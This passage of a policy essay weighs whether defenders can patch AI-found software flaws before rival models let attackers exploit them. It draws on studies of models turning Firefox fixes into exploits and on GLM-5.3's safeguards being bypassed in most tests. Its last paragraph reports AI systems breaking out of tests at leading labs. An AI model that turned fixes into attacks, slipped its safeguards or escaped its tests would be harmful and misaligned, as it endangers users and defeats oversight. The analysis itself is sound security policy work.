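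Human review is the bottleneck. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by 8 October Anthropic had checked by hand about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It has since begun sending unchecked reports, along with a tool for sorting them, to maintainers who ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine were still undecided. Curl's code has had years of close scrutiny, so other projects may find their reports more useful, but a volunteer with a neglected project may have less time than Stenberg to read them.

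### The open model and the unshipped fixes

Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix some time before the finished update reaches users, an interval security researchers call the patch gap. An attacker who studies the change can learn which flaw it repairs and attack everyone still running the old version. The gap used to be fairly safe, because turning a fix into an attack took skilled people weeks.

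At the end of October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that Epoch AI had given GLM-5.3 this job. Using only information that was public at the time, the model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. None of the companies that hosted the model stopped the work. A real attacker could have used them to read files on the computer of anyone who visited a hostile web page.

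Several facts limit what can be concluded from this. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on preparation before the individual attacks became cheap. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which the team reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The team spent a similar sum trying to attack Google's Chrome browser and failed. They explicitly make no claim about the overall offence-defence balance.

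Anthropic had found much the same with its own model in June. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them, the first in under an hour. The attacks ran against Firefox's JavaScript engine alone, an easier target than the whole browser that GLM-5.3 attacked. Anthropic's best public model at the time built two. So in June an outsider without Mythos Preview could do some of this, and by October anyone renting GLM-5.3 could do a good deal of it.

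In September, Anthropic warned about GLM-5.3, a rival's free model, though it has a commercial interest in such warnings. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks defeated the model's safeguards in at least 64% of tests. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

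### Three durations

Whether a defenders-first programme works depends on the lag before others match the leader's model, the time it takes to write a fix, and the time users take to install it. Suppose the leader's model finds a flaw on the first day and the defenders start work at once. If writing and installing the fix together take less time than the lag, users are safe before anyone else has a model that could find the flaw. If the lag ends after the fix is ready but before many users have installed it, attackers can target those users. If the lag ends before the fix is written, attackers can target all users.

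Defenders had a head start of about 20 weeks, from the launch of Glasswing to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for the general lag in hacking would give them a little longer. The typical installation times for Firefox come from Xiao and colleagues, and the rest come from Microsoft's data, as reported in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*.

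| Software | Typical time to reach users | Time left to write the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 19 days from public fix to release, then a restart | About 17 weeks |
| Windows workstations | About 2 weeks | About 18 weeks |
| Linux servers | Can exceed 10 weeks | Less than 10 weeks in those cases |
| Network appliances, such as firewalls | Can exceed a year | None in those cases |

The developers of a well-run browser can easily fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Mozilla's engineers began adding fixes within hours of receiving Anthropic's first reports, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. The owner of an old firewall can be attacked before installing a fix, even if the fix is ready on the first day.

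Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use, so half the machines take longer. If organisations install fixes at a steady rate with that median, about a third of them will still be vulnerable after 20 weeks, even if the fix is available immediately. If the fix takes 60 days to write, more than half will be. Verizon's median for the same kind of flaw is lower, at 43 days, but it rose from 32 the year before. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes a Verizon analyst as saying that telling people to patch faster is no longer an argument, because they can't.

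#### A fix that gives the flaw away

Publishing a fix starts a second race, between users installing the update and attackers using it to build an attack. The leader's head start no longer protects anyone at that point, because attackers can learn the flaw by studying the fix.

For years, users who installed updates within two weeks were usually protected before attackers could exploit the flaws. The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix, and in a 2020 sample of 25 flaws, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them. With GLM-5.3, developing an attack takes at most two days, so if a fix is public for 19 days before it is released to users, they are exposed for at least 17. Firefox now ships an update every week, but a fix that waits the full week still leaves users exposed for at least five days.

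Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes secret until they are ready to ship. That would help most with open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. It would help less with Windows, because Mythos Preview also built eight working attacks from Microsoft's finished updates, without the source code. And if attackers have models that can find the same flaws on their own, each week of secrecy is also a risk. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has seen several cases where a second researcher independently found a flaw that AI had already found. The team now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up.

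#### What attackers have actually done

Attackers have used these capabilities less than the experiments would suggest. According to Hackaday, only around 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 were on the American government's list of actively exploited flaws by November. The security firm Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter, on average three days after disclosure. But only 8% of the threat reports it followed involved operational use of AI. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) quotes a Rapid7 vice president who says that an AI-driven surge in exploitation "hasn't materialized".

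His data end in September, a month after GLM-5.3 came out. In November Google reported at least one operation that no longer needed a person to turn a new fix into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). This is what the Firefox study warned about, found in the wild within weeks, though one operation isn't a surge. Even with a working attack, a criminal still has to choose victims, reach them, avoid detection and get paid.

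Weisiger considers hacking the field where a superhuman AI could most plausibly outdo people by a wide margin, but he expects limits even there. Russia has had every reason to use its best cyber weapons against Ukraine but hasn't disabled the country, and he sees no reliable way for an AI to reach systems that aren't connected to a network.

### What two cases can establish

The atomic monopoly shows that sole possession of an overwhelming weapon doesn't automatically let a state dominate its rivals, even for four years. The Firefox study is a counterexample to the opposite claim, that spreading a capability automatically protects people from those who have it. GLM-5.3 gave attackers and defenders new capabilities on the same day, and slow patching determined who was exposed.

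Neither case shows how often a lead would turn into domination, because the leader chose restraint in both. Truman could have ordered more bombs sooner and threatened to use them, as Russell wanted. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to one government for spying, which would have exploited the thousands of flaws the model found instead of getting them fixed. The outcome might have been very different if a less scrupulous actor had held the same technology with the same lead.

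The early stockpile was also too small to win a war by itself, and the supply of uranium limited how fast it could grow. An AI lead that compounded, with each model helping to build the next, would face no such limit until chips or electricity ran short. But software is easier to defend in one respect, because one engineer's repair can protect 200 million Firefox users through an update. An update could not have protected Soviet cities from the bomb, and it could not protect people from an engineered virus.

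The two cases are least useful for understanding an AI system that pursues its own aims, since the bomb had none. In computer security, Moody's lists cases of AI systems breaking out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and says that nobody has publicly documented a campaign by criminals or spies on a comparable scale. The largest known AI-run attack therefore began inside a leading company, with a system the company was still testing, and wider access to the previous quarter's model would not have helped prevent it.
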